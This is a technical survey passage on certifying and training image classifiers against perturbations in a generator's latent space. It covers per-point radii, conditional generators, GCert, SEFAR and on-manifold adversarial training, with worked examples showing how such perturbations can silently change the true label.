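*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model more selectively. Its program changes one StyleGAN style variable at a time. The model receives the original image, the altered one and a map of the differences, and decides whether the change affects the feature that defines the class. For the class "wearing glasses", a change to the glasses is relevant but a change to the eyebrows is not. The model then relabels the images with relevant changes, while the others keep their old labels. This saves work, but a wrong decision about one variable can mislabel a whole group of images. To check the models, the study collected 1,069 answers from 69 people about the relevance of changes and the new labels.

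For a latent ball, a model judge is most useful as a first filter. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 images from a directed search have changed label, and that the judge catches 90% of changes and wrongly flags 5% of the other images. It will flag about 509 images, of which 9 are real changes. People can then check 509 images instead of 10,000, and one confirmed change shows that the ball is not label-constant. If people confirm none of the flagged images, they still need to label a random sample of the unflagged ones, because the judge may have missed the same changes as the classifier.

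## Narrowing a certificate to changes that keep the label

If people find a clear 5 in a latent ball certified as "3", the tester can shrink the ball, use a conditional generator, certify only some kinds of change, measure distance differently, or require different answers in different parts of the ball. Each repair needs some information about where the true label changes.

### A separate radius for each code

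Most certificates use one radius for every image. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, explain why no single radius works well. In their example, some points lie close to another class and others lie far from it. If the radius is large enough to suit the distant points, balls around the close points overlap with balls from the other class, and no classifier can give the correct label throughout both. A radius small enough to prevent this overlap requires less robustness at the distant points than a classifier could provide.

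They give each point $x$ its own region instead. With $d$ for distance and $S_x$ for the set of all points that are ambiguous or have a different label from $x$,

$$V_x=\{x' : d(x,x')<d(x',S_x)\}$$

A point for which both classes are equally likely gets a region that contains only itself. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that a classifier can give the same answer throughout each region without losing any accuracy. If the nearest code in $S_x$ is at distance $D$, the region contains the ball of radius $D/2$.

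Nobody knows $D$. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) defines a classifier's robustness radius as the size of the smallest input change that alters its output, and $D$ is the same quantity for the true labeling. A search for label changes can only give an upper bound on $D$, because it may miss a smaller change that also alters the true label.

How loose the bound is depends on the search direction. If the class boundary is flat and lies at distance $D$, a search at an angle $\theta$ from the shortest route crosses it at distance $D/\cos\theta$. At 60 degrees this is $2D$, so halving it gives a ball that just reaches the boundary. A random direction in 100 dimensions usually crosses at more than $10D$, if it crosses at all, and halving that distance would leave a ball of radius more than $5D$, which extends well past the boundary into other classes.

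The repair has failed if people find a label change inside the reduced ball. It may be failing if the smallest distance found to a label change keeps falling as the search continues. The radii will also be small for an unconditional generator. With ten equally common classes, at least half of the radii must be below 0.36.

### A conditional generator

With a conditional generator, the tester can fix the class input $y$ and certify that $f(G(z,y))=y$ for every $z$ in a ball. If the generator always produces an image of class $y$, every image generated from the ball has the label $y$, and the radius needs no further limit.

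However, training does not guarantee that the generator's images match the class input. Training lowers an average loss, which can be low even if a few latent codes produce 5s when the class input is 3. Separate generators for each class, such as Stutz and colleagues' class-specific VAE-GANs, have the same weakness. If a ball contains one of these bad codes, a classifier can pass certification on that ball only by misclassifying the image the code produces.

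The isoperimetric inequality tells us how rare bad codes must be. For at most 1% of balls of radius 0.5 to contain a wrong image, the share of wrong images must be no more than

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.01)-0.5\big)\approx0.0024$$

For radius 1, the limit is about 0.00044, or one image in 2,300. To establish this with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 6,800 random images without finding a wrong one. Even a generator that meets the limit may not be good enough, because the inequality assumes that the bad codes lie together in the most favorable arrangement, and when they are scattered, more balls contain one.

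Truncation can lower the error rate, but the certificate then covers less varied images.

### Certifying one kind of change with GCert

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, certify one kind of change at a time, such as rotating a digit or closing a person's eyes. Their framework, GCert, represents each kind of change as a direction in latent space. In an ordinary generator, a single direction often changes several things at once. They criticize certificates for a path between two pictures for the same problem, since a path between two views of a face may also change the person's gender.

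GCert therefore requires the generator to have two properties, independence and continuity.

**Independence.** A small step $\Delta z$ changes the image by about $J_G(z)\Delta z$, where $J_G$ is the matrix used in the projected gradient search. Yuan and colleagues split $J_G^{\top}J_G$ into a matrix of low rank $r$ and a remainder that they treat as noise. The singular vectors of the low-rank matrix are perpendicular directions in latent space. Moving along the first $r$ changes the image, and moving along the rest leaves it almost unchanged. A generator of celebrity faces had about 35 directions that change the image, and one for CIFAR-10 had two to four.

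To change one part of the picture, such as the eyes, they take a direction $v$ that changes the eyes and project it onto the directions that leave everything else alone:

$$s=BB^{\top}v$$

The columns of $B$ are the directions that do not affect the rest of the picture. Because $J_G$ describes the generator only near the starting code, a long step in direction $s$ may still cause other changes.

**Continuity.** The image must change neither too fast nor too slowly as the code moves. For some constant $C$,

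$$\frac{1}{C}\|z-z'\|\;\le\; d\big(G(z),G(z')\big)\;\le\; C\,\|z-z'\|$$

Yuan and colleagues retrain the generator with an extra penalty to achieve this. Each training step draws two random codes, $z_0$ and $z_1$, and a code $z_\lambda$ that lies a share $\lambda$ of the way from one to the other. The penalty is in effect

$$\big\|G(z_\lambda)-\lambda\,G(z_1)-(1-\lambda)\,G(z_0)\big\|$$

The penalty is smallest when the image in between is a weighted average of the two end images, which discourages sudden jumps. But if the ends are a 3 and a 5, the average is a faint 3 on top of a faint 5, which has no clear label. The generator's ordinary training loss favors realistic images, so the result is a compromise, but the penalty may still widen the strip of ambiguous images between classes.

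After retraining, certification works as follows:

1. Find the latent code $z$ of the image.
2. Choose a direction $s$ and a largest step $\delta$, which gives the end point $z'=z+\delta s$.
3. Pass the whole segment from $z$ to $z'$ through the generator and the classifier. If both networks consist of piecewise linear functions, the result is a chain of straight pieces.
4. Check that the original class has the highest score on every piece.

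Yuan and colleagues replace the S-shaped activation functions in the generator's last layer with clipped straight lines. For a fixed number of layers, the running time then grows polynomially with the width of the network, whereas exact methods for a whole region can take exponential time. Certifying an MNIST digit took less than four seconds with their largest classifiers.

### What "sound" leaves out

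Yuan and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that a GCert certificate is sound if and only if both the verifier and the latent segment are sound. A sound verifier never misses a changed answer. A sound segment contains every image the chosen change can produce, and a complete segment contains no other images. A sound certificate for rotation up to 30 degrees therefore covers every rotation in that range.

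The soundness of the segment depends on continuity, which the penalty encourages but does not guarantee for a trained network. Yuan and colleagues used 10,000 inputs to estimate $C$ as 2 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10.

Even with perfect continuity, the lemma does not involve the true label. If the chosen direction also carries class information, a sound certificate includes every image in its range whose true label has changed. On 100 MNIST digits, the average rotation that four classifiers provably tolerated ranged from 41.1 to 90 degrees. A 1 rotated by 90 degrees is a horizontal dash, so a classifier that still outputs "1" is not obviously better than one that stops doing so at a smaller angle, although Yuan and colleagues treat a higher tolerance as better.

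The same problem affects their test of a network that checks whether two photographs show the same person. When they closed the eyes or added glasses, the network's answer stayed the same for 60% to 70% of the images along the path. Closing someone's eyes does not change who they are, so most of the changed answers are probably errors. When they changed the size of the nose, the answer stayed the same for 90% to 95% of the images. A face with a very different nose may look like someone else, so some of the changed answers could be right.

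For driving, Yuan and colleagues certified only changes in rain and fog. They left out changes to the scene's geometry because moving the road changes the correct steering angle. Certification succeeded for 96.2% of 500 images with light fog and 61.7% with heavy fog.

People can check a segment much more easily than a ball. Twenty evenly spaced images, including both ends, are enough to show at least one image from any stretch longer than about 5% of the path where the label has changed.

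Choosing the directions still requires human judgment. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* gets its directions from similar photographs without using their labels, so the directions can include changes to the smile that the classifier is supposed to detect. Using only photographs with the same label would reduce this problem, but the differences between broad and slight smiles might still point toward no smile.

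Naming the generator's latent directions does not ensure that moves along them keep the label either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use a generator with switches for visual concepts and certify that a classifier's answer stays the same when up to a given number of switches flip. One of their datasets contains 200 bird species, with concepts taken from a list of expert-defined visual features that help to tell species apart. Flipping five of the 15 concepts may therefore produce a different species or a bird that does not exist. On these birds, a classifier that bases its answer on concepts changed its answer more often than an ordinary one. We would need labels for the edited birds to tell whether this was fragility or a correct response to a different bird.

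### Requirements that name what must stay the same

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, start from a written requirement and change only features that a domain expert considers irrelevant to it. One of their requirements is that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 meters in front of it in the same lane. The other vehicle's color may change, but the vehicle must stay where it is. If $x'$ is an edited version of an image on which the network $N$ met the requirement, the test is

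$$\mathrm{pre}(x')\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{post}\big(N(x')\big)$$

Here "pre" means that the vehicle is there, and "post" means that the car does not accelerate. If an edit removes the vehicle, the image does not count as a failure of the network.

SEFAR tests networks but does not prove anything about them. A diffusion model edits one feature at a time and is instructed to preserve the rest. When the diffusion model changed the color of the vehicle in front to green, the network violated the requirement in 39.7% of tests.

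Instructing the diffusion model to keep the precondition also doesn't guarantee that it will. In automatic checks, the precondition still held in 93.4% of edited images on average, but in only 71.4% when the edit changed the density of trees in scenes that had to keep a green traffic light and a clear lane, which was the worst result. Mozumder and colleagues looked at samples and concluded that the checks underestimated how often the precondition held. However, their algorithm for collecting failures checks only the postcondition, so it can count an image as a failure even if the edit broke the precondition. The average failure rate was 16.3%, so if several percent of the images had lost the precondition, they could make up a large part of the reported failures.

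Separate certificates for each direction are also not enough, because they would not cover combined changes. In their results for one steering requirement, changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, changing the traffic light pole in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%.

### Distances that follow perception

Another repair is to replace Euclidean latent distance. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, measure latent steps by their effect on the internal features of a network trained to resist pixel attacks. If $h_k$ is the output of its layer $k$ and $w_k$ is a weight that corrects for the layer's size, the squared length of a small step $\delta$ is approximately

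$$\sum_k w_k\,\big\|h_k(G(z+\delta))-h_k(G(z))\big\|_2^2$$

A ball under this distance shrinks where the picture changes quickly, which is often near a class boundary.

Zaher and colleagues compared four kinds of path between the same pictures. A straight line in latent space passed through warped images of unclear class. The shortest path measured by pixel difference blended unrelated features, and the shortest path measured by an ordinary network's features had fading and abrupt changes of class. Along the shortest path measured by the robust network's features, the pictures changed gradually and stayed realistic. In a separate measurement on animal photographs, the average perceptual change per step was 0.51 for the straight line and 0.07 for their path. Their method minimizes a similar quantity, so we should expect it to do well here.

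None of this keeps the label fixed. Zaher and colleagues designed their paths to explain what would change a classifier's answer, so a path can turn a cat into a dog even though every step is small.

A better distance cannot avoid the need for labels if it must respect every class boundary, because Lemma 4 of Tramèr and colleagues shows that finding such a distance is as hard as classification itself. The distance used by Zaher and colleagues already depends on labels, since its network learned from labeled ImageNet photographs. Those labels may not suit another task. For example, a network trained to recognize animals and objects may not place a 3 far from a 5.

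Zaher and colleagues also warn that the distance is reliable only for images similar to the network's training data, and that it cannot repair a bad generator. They do not certify any classifier. A tester could fix the distance at the starting code, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid, and certify the classifier over that ellipsoid. People would still have to look at images from the ellipsoid to find a radius that keeps the label.

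### Different answers in different parts of the ball

If a ball contains both 3s and 5s, the tester can keep it and require "3" in one part and "5" in the other. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes Tiler, a method of this kind for networks that estimate a property of a scene from an image. Tiler divides the possible scenes into small tiles, finds the range of correct answers for each tile, and compares it with the range of the network's outputs. This verifies correctness itself, up to a stated tolerance, but only because the scene determines the correct answer. The Squiggles generator also determines the true label, but a learned generator has no formula for it, so people would have to supply the boundary between labels, and any error in that boundary would carry over into the requirement.

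A less demanding option is to certify a set of answers. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, allow a classifier's top few classes to swap places as long as no class from outside the group overtakes them. Users can specify which classes may form a group, such as highways and pastures, which can appear in the same satellite image. Let $A$ be the set of top classes, $f_j$ the score for class $j$, and $K_{ji}$ a bound on how fast the difference between scores $j$ and $i$ can change. The set is certified at radius $\eta$ if, for every $j$ in $A$,

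$$f_j-\max_{i\notin A}\big(f_i+\eta K_{ji}\big)>0$$

Leino and Fredrikson apply this to images. For a latent ball, $K_{ji}$ would have to account for both the generator and the classifier. A certificate for "3 or 5" is correct for every clear 3 and 5 in the ball, but it does not guarantee that the classifier can tell them apart. The certificate is wrong if the ball contains an 8.

The tester can also exclude ambiguous codes, but the rule for excluding them should not depend on the classifiers under test. Zhang and colleagues keep only images on which their two classifiers agree, and use the shared prediction as the reference label. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes many of the images that are difficult for either classifier and keeps those to which both give the same wrong label.

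### One claim, from start to finish

The two-digit generator from the section on certificates has a known boundary between 3s and 5s, at $z_1=0$, so we can check the repairs on it. Its second coordinate changes only the brightness of the lower bowl. The original claim, which the flawed classifier there meets, is:

> The classifier is robust within latent distance 0.2 of the code (0.1, 0).

A tester who does not know where the boundary is searches from this code toward a known 5 at $(-0.2, 0.3)$. The label changes at $(0, 0.1)$, about 0.14 from the start, although the nearest label change is only 0.1 away. Halving the measured distance gives a radius of 0.07, which is safe here because the search was only 45 degrees off the shortest route to the boundary.

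All images in the smaller ball are 3s, but in about 18% of it the two upper strokes differ in brightness by less than 0.5, and people may not agree on a label. The tester excludes these. The bowl's brightness carries no information about the class, so a separate certificate can go much further in that direction. It should still have a limit, because at $z_2=-8$ the bowl disappears. The claim becomes:

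> For the image at code (0.1, 0), the classifier outputs "3" for every generated image within Euclidean latent distance 0.07 whose upper strokes differ in brightness by at least 0.5. This brightness condition excludes 18% of the ball. The classifier also outputs "3" when only the bowl changes, for $z_2$ from −2 to 2. In one search, the nearest label change we found was at distance 0.14.

This is true of both the flawed classifier and a perfect one, so it doesn't distinguish them. To distinguish them, the tester can return to radius 0.2 and require "3" where $z_1\ge0.0625$, "5" where $z_1\le-0.0625$, and no particular label in between. The perfect classifier passes this test, but the flawed one fails because it labels the clear 5s in this ball "3". The excluded band covers only 5% of random codes but a third of this ball, so a single figure for the whole generator would understate how much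 of the ball the claim leaves out.

For a learned generator, the wording should report:

- the generator, its training data, whether it is conditional, and any truncation;
- how the tester chose the starting codes, and how many have no certificate because the classifier failed or the verifier ran out of time;
- the norm, the rule for setting each radius, and the spread of the radii as well as their average;
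- the kinds of change covered, and whether the certificate covers them in combination;
- the required answer, whether it is one label, a set of labels or a different label in each region;
- the rule for excluding codes, who applied it, and the share of each ball it removes;
- how people labeled the images, how hard the tester searched for label changes, and the nearest one found;
- whether the guarantee is a proof or a statistical result, with its failure probability.

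## Training a classifier on latent perturbations

Developers can train a classifier on the images that fooled it in a latent search. On-manifold adversarial training searches a ball around each training image's latent code for the image that the classifier gets most wrong, then trains the classifier to give that image the original label. Several studies found that this also made classifiers more accurate on ordinary images. But if the search changes the digit in an image from a 3 to a 5, training teaches the classifier to label a 5 as a 3.

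### One training step

Stutz and colleagues write the training problem as

$$\min_w\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}\;\ell_w\big(G(z_n+\zeta),\,y_n\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\ell_w$ for its loss with those weights. Training image $n$ has the latent code $z_n$ and the label $y_n$. For each batch of images, their training does the following:

1. Encode each image with the encoder for its class.
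2. Start from a random code within $\eta$ of the result.
3. Take 40 gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss, clipping every coordinate to within $\eta$ of its original value.
4. Decode the final code, and give the new picture the label of the original.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on a mix of half unmodified images and half new ones.

The label $y_n$ stays the same throughout, and no step checks whether it still fits the new picture.

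### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset called FONTS to test the idea without relying on a learned generator. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, slants, resizes and rotates by up to 90 degrees either way. The program is differentiable, so it can serve as a perfect generator. It keeps the letter fixed during an attack, so the label is right by construction. People might not always agree with the label, though, because an H turned on its side looks much like an I with serifs.

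They also used three datasets of real images: EMNIST (a larger relative of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST, and CelebA faces labeled male or female. For each class in these datasets, they trained a separate VAE-GAN with codes of ten numbers. Each number could change by up to 0.3 but had to stay between −2 and 2.

**Pixel attacks leave the manifold.** For each ordinary adversarial example on FONTS, the team searched for the closest image the program could draw of the same letter in the same typeface. The closest image was almost always the original, so the attack had moved almost at right angles to the manifold. On EMNIST, they used the flat space through 50 similar images in place of the manifold and got the same result.

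They argue that if a well-trained classifier has nearly constant loss along the manifold, the gradient has almost no component along it, so an attack that follows the gradient must leave the manifold.

The right angle is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems. FONTS images have 784 pixels and only six directions of shift, slant, size and rotation, so a random pixel change would also have about 99.6% of its length at right angles to those six directions. For the 50 directions used on EMNIST, the figure is about 97%. The measurement shows that the attacks leave the manifold, but most pixel changes would also leave it.

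### On-manifold robustness and test error

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and measured how often a latent attack succeeded on test images the networks classified correctly. With more training images, test error and this success rate fell. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed, except for networks trained against such attacks. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", because an on-manifold adversarial example is a possible test image that the classifier gets wrong.

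In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele repeat the comparison with other networks and attacks, and find that the link between test error and the success of latent attacks holds for all of them. The link is weaker for attacks designed on one network and tried on another. These often succeeded less than 10% of the time on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, compared with 80% or more for direct attacks.

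Test error and on-manifold robustness are related, but test error is an average over images, while on-manifold robustness depends on the worst image in each ball. If a classifier gets 1% of the images wrong from a generator with Gaussian latent codes, the isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least 2.1% of codes lie within 0.3 of a mistake. The true share can be much higher if the mistakes are scattered.

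Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, trained one MNIST network normally and another on latent attacks. The normally trained network had 98.8% accuracy on ordinary digits and 10.7% under a latent attack, while the other had 98.6% and 96.8%. Latent training can therefore improve on-manifold robustness with almost no change in test error. Adding training images improves both, which explains the pattern that Stutz and colleagues saw.

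### When training helps

On FONTS, latent training with the perfect generator reduced test error considerably, especially with few training images. Using a learned VAE-GAN instead preserved most of this benefit. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and shrank further on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the VAE-GANs were worse.

The search is necessary. According to the supplement, moving each code in a random direction did not help. The search does not always need a learned generator. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, searching over shifts, slants, sizes and rotations of the real images recovered the benefit, and worked better than applying the same changes at random.

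### Does a separate generator for each class keep the label?

Stutz and colleagues rely on class-specific generators to keep the label fixed. A generator trained only on 1s learns $p(x|1)$, the distribution of pictures of 1s. But their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example requires 1 to be the most probable class for the picture, which is a different condition.

Suppose 1s and 7s are equally common, and a slanted stroke with a short bar is three times as common among 7s as among 1s. If no other digit looks like it, an image of this stroke has a 75% probability of being a 7. The generator for 1s can still produce it, because some people write their 1s that way. Training a classifier on the image with the label "1" teaches the less likely answer, even if the generator has learned the distribution of 1s perfectly.

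In a test reported in the supplement, Stutz and colleagues replaced the separate generators with one VAE-GAN trained on all classes and reduced the latent limit from 0.3 to 0.1. Some attacked digits still turned into other digits, and classifiers trained on these images did slightly worse than normally trained ones on both FONTS and EMNIST. A smaller limit should weaken the benefit but not reverse it, so the wrong labels are a plausible cause, as Stutz and colleagues conclude. They did not count how many labels had changed.

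### What a wrong label teaches

The two-digit generator from the section on certificates makes the harm easy to calculate. Its first coordinate $z_1$ determines the digit, which is a 3 above 0 and a 5 below. Suppose a classifier gives "3" the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(kz_1+b)}},\qquad k=20,\quad b=0$$

Its cutoff lies at $-b/k=0$, so it is always right.

Take a training image at $z_1=0.1$, a clear 3, and a latent limit of 0.2. The search lowers $p$ as far as it can and ends at $z_1=-0.1$, where the picture is a clear 5. The classifier correctly gives "3" a probability of only 0.12, but training compares this with the old label "3" and records a large loss of 2.13. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives

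$$b=0+0.881,\qquad k=20-0.088,\qquad \text{new cutoff}=-\frac{0.881}{19.912}\approx-0.044$$

The classifier now labels 5s between −0.044 and 0 as 3s, so a move from 0.1 to −0.04 causes a new invariance error.

Training images of 5s push the cutoff back. If both digits are equally common, the pushes balance overall in this simple model, and the classifier mostly becomes less confident. But developers often compare classifiers by counting mistakes under attack, and these counts do not balance. The table assumes random Gaussian codes and counts an image as correct only if the classifier gives its original label throughout the ball.

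| Cutoff | Mistakes on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack, radius 0.2 | Accuracy under attack, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 0% | 84.1% | 31.7% |
| −0.2 | 7.9% | 84.5% | 32.7% |
| −1 | 34.1% | 61.5% | 52.3% |
| None, always "3" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At radius 0.2, the cutoffs −0.2 and 0.2 give the highest accuracy under attack. A developer who selects for that accuracy would reject the perfect classifier in favor of one that misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary images. At radius 1, even a classifier that labels every image "3" has higher accuracy under attack than the perfect one.

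Giving each attacked image its own true label removes the problem. The perfect classifier then has 100% accuracy at both radii.

### Training on latent and pixel attacks together

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tried latent training on photographs. They trained a StyleGAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, and replaced each photograph with the closest picture that the StyleGAN could produce. This puts every training image exactly on the generator's manifold. Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the losses from two attacks on each image:

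$$\min_w\sum_n\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_w\big(G(z_n)+\delta,\,y_n\big)+\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}\ell_w\big(G(z_n+\zeta),\,y_n\big)\Big]$$

The pixel limit $\varepsilon$ was $4/255$ and the latent limit $\eta$ was 0.02. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first four columns of results use the StyleGAN copies, and the last uses the original photographs without an attack.

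| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack | Fog attack | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 67.2 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 | 19.8 | 71.1 |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.8 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 79.2 |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| Both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 | 31.8 | 74.7 |

Training on latent attacks improved accuracy on unattacked images but gave almost no protection against a strong pixel attack. The network trained on five-step latent attacks scored 21.7% against a single-step pixel attack, so testing with only that weaker attack would have suggested some protection. Training on both latent and pixel attacks kept nearly all the pixel robustness and also did better against fog, which none of the networks had trained on.

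The gain on original photographs is less certain than it looks. The normally trained network had also learned from StyleGAN copies, so its 67.2% partly reflects the difference between copies and photographs. A network trained on the original photographs would be a fairer comparison.

This StyleGAN does not take a class as input, so only the small limit on latent perturbations keeps the label from changing. Even the best network misclassified 72.5% of images under the latent attack. Lin and colleagues describe no label check, so some of these apparent errors may be correct classifications of images whose class has changed. The limit is also hard to compare with those in other studies. The conference version of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* uses StyleGAN's extended latent space, while the preprint describes the ordinary intermediate one, and the same numerical limit allows different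 changes in each space.

Lin and colleagues also tried a variant based on TRADES, a training method that penalizes any difference between the classifier's answers before and after an attack. The attack terms in this variant do not use the label, but they still penalize a classifier that correctly changes its answer when a 3 becomes a 5, so the variant does not avoid invariance errors. Adding the latent term raised accuracy under latent attack from 8.9% to 26.8% and lowered accuracy under pixel attack from 46.1% to 42.6%.

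An earlier method by Jalal and colleagues, *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), combines the attacks one after the other. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as a search over a generator's manifold for the worst perturbations, in a min-max problem like PGD training's. According to Lin and colleagues, Jalal's team fine-tuned an adversarially trained network and made it more robust on MNIST. *Fortified Networks* (2018) calls training on such examples an effective defense. The order may matter, as it did for Rauter and colleagues, whose network kept more of its protection against pixel attacks when they trained on both kinds of image together.

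### Changing only what should not matter

Gowal, Cemgil and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, protect the label by restricting which parts of the code can change. They split the code into a part $z_\parallel$ that may affect the label and a part $z_\perp$ that should not, and search only over the second:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde z_\perp}\;\ell_w\big(G(z_\parallel,\tilde z_\perp),\,y\big)\Big]$$

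In StyleGAN, the coarse styles, which control features such as pose, serve as $z_\parallel$, and the fine styles, which mainly control color, serve as $z_\perp$. One ordinary classifier labeled a face "not smiling" with about 99% confidence, then labeled it "smiling" with about 99% confidence after a change in fine style.

The paper's method, AdvMix, raised accuracy under this attack from 18.6% to 74.6% for smiles, while random changes in fine style raised it to only 23.5%. AdvMix also raised accuracy on unmodified CelebA faces by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points for each of the four attributes tested.

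An experiment with colored digits suggests that the search helps most when the variation the classifier needs to learn is rare. The team trained a linear classifier on red, green and blue digits, using StyleGANs trained on different mixtures of these colors. When the StyleGAN's training digits were 99.9% red, random mixing gave 53.6% accuracy on unmodified test digits and AdvMix gave 85.0%. When all colors were common, random mixing did slightly better, at 88.6% compared with 85.1%.

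The assumption about labels is reasonable for smiles. The fine styles work at resolutions of 128 by 128 pixels and above, and the classifier takes 64 by 64 images of faces, so a change in fine style is unlikely to reshape the mouth. The other three attributes are harder to judge because Gowal and colleagues considered them sensitive and didn't name them. The researchers list make-up and skin tone among the changes that StyleGAN can produce, and CelebA has labels for heavy make-up and pale skin. For those labels, AdvMix would train the classifier to ignore the features it should detect.

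### Where the results conflict

Xiao and colleagues also compared training methods, using conditional generators to preserve the label. The table gives their accuracies in percent.

| Training | MNIST: no attack | MNIST: pixel | MNIST: latent | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: pixel | CIFAR-10: latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Pixel attacks | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
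| Latent attacks | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| Both | 98.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |

Their ImageNet results are identical to those of Lin and colleagues in every shared entry but one, so the two papers together provide only one ImageNet experiment.

Latent training improved accuracy on ordinary images in the studies by Stutz, Lin and Gowal and their respective colleagues, but lowered it by 12.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in this table. The amount of data explains some of the differences. Stutz and colleagues saw the largest gains with few training images, and a network that already classifies 98.8% of MNIST digits correctly has little room to improve. The amount of data does not explain a large loss, but a poor generator might, because the network is then trained on distorted images and tested on real ones. Lin and colleagues avoided this mismatch in their main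 tests by using StyleGAN copies of images for both training and testing. Only Stutz and colleagues varied the quality of the generator while keeping the dataset fixed, by comparing the true and learned generators for FONTS, so this explanation for CIFAR-10 remains a guess.

**The strength of latent attacks.** Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. Xiao and colleagues conclude instead that latent attacks are stronger, but for normally trained networks their results support this only on CIFAR-10. The sizes of the attacks also matter. Xiao and colleagues allowed a latent step of 1 on MNIST, compared with 0.3 for Stutz and colleagues, and neither number has a fixed equivalent in pixels. The amount of training data may matter too, since the Squiggles network had a far larger training set and was robust to latent attack.

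To make a fairer comparison, Xiao and colleagues gave two attacks the same pixel limit but different directions. One attack used the directions in which images of a class vary most, as a stand-in for the manifold, and the other used the directions in which they vary least. On CIFAR-10, with 500 directions each, a normally trained network was 12% accurate against the first attack and 22% against the second. The paper reports the same pattern for an adversarially trained network, but the accuracies in its text are 66.4% against the first attack and 58.7% against the second. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion unless they were swapped in the text.

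Pixel training gave little protection against the latent attacks of Lin, Xiao and their colleagues, but it raised accuracy against fine-style changes from 18.6% to 60.9% for smiles. This is probably because fine styles mostly change color, and pixel attacks also make small color changes.

Xiao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the two kinds of training protect against different attacks. They model each class as a Gaussian cloud and calculate how training changes the variance $\lambda$ that the classifier fits in each direction. If the data fill only some directions, latent training multiplies the variance in each of those by the same factor, while pixel training uses a factor that depends on $\lambda$:

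$$\text{latent: }\;\frac12+\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac1L},\qquad \text{pixel: }\;\frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{L\lambda}}$$

A larger $L$ means a weaker attack, and $L$ is on a different scale in each method. With $L=4$ in both formulas, latent training multiplies every variance by about 1.46. Pixel training multiplies a variance of $\lambda=1$ by the same factor, but a variance of $\lambda=0.01$ by about 30. Pixel training therefore prepares the classifier mainly for changes in directions where real images hardly vary. The calculation keeps each point's original label, so it does not cover points that cross into the other class.

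### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, use generators to restrain a pixel attack. Their datasets have many images of some classes and few of others. For each class $y$, a small generator $G_y$ produces feature vectors, the numbers that the classifier computes just before its final layer, instead of pictures. The attack then maximizes

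$$\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,\min_z\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-G_y(z)\big\|_2^2,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where $\phi$ computes the features and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages images whose features do not look like those of class $y$, including images that have turned into another class. But the features come from the classifier in training. If they do not respond to the difference between a 3 and a 5, the penalty does not either.

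On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest, adding this constraint raised accuracy under a strong standard attack from 25.9% to 27.6% overall and from 12.1% to 15.8% for the rarest classes. The full method reached 34.6% and 20.0%, but it also spreads the classes evenly in feature space, so the manifold constraint accounts for only part of the gain.

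Even that part may have little to do with a manifold. The paper trains each generator to minimize the average of $\|G_y(z)-\phi(x)\|^2$ over images $x$ and unrelated random codes $z$. The best solution ignores $z$ and returns the average feature vector of the class. If training comes close to this solution, the "manifold" is nearly a single point, and the penalty keeps attacked images near the center of their class.

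Latent training is safest when no latent step can change the label. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trains a classifier to tell AI-generated images from real ones. It perturbs the random noise from which a generator makes each image, and the label "generated" remains correct whatever the image shows. Training on these images helped the detector generalize much more than training on pixel attacks did.

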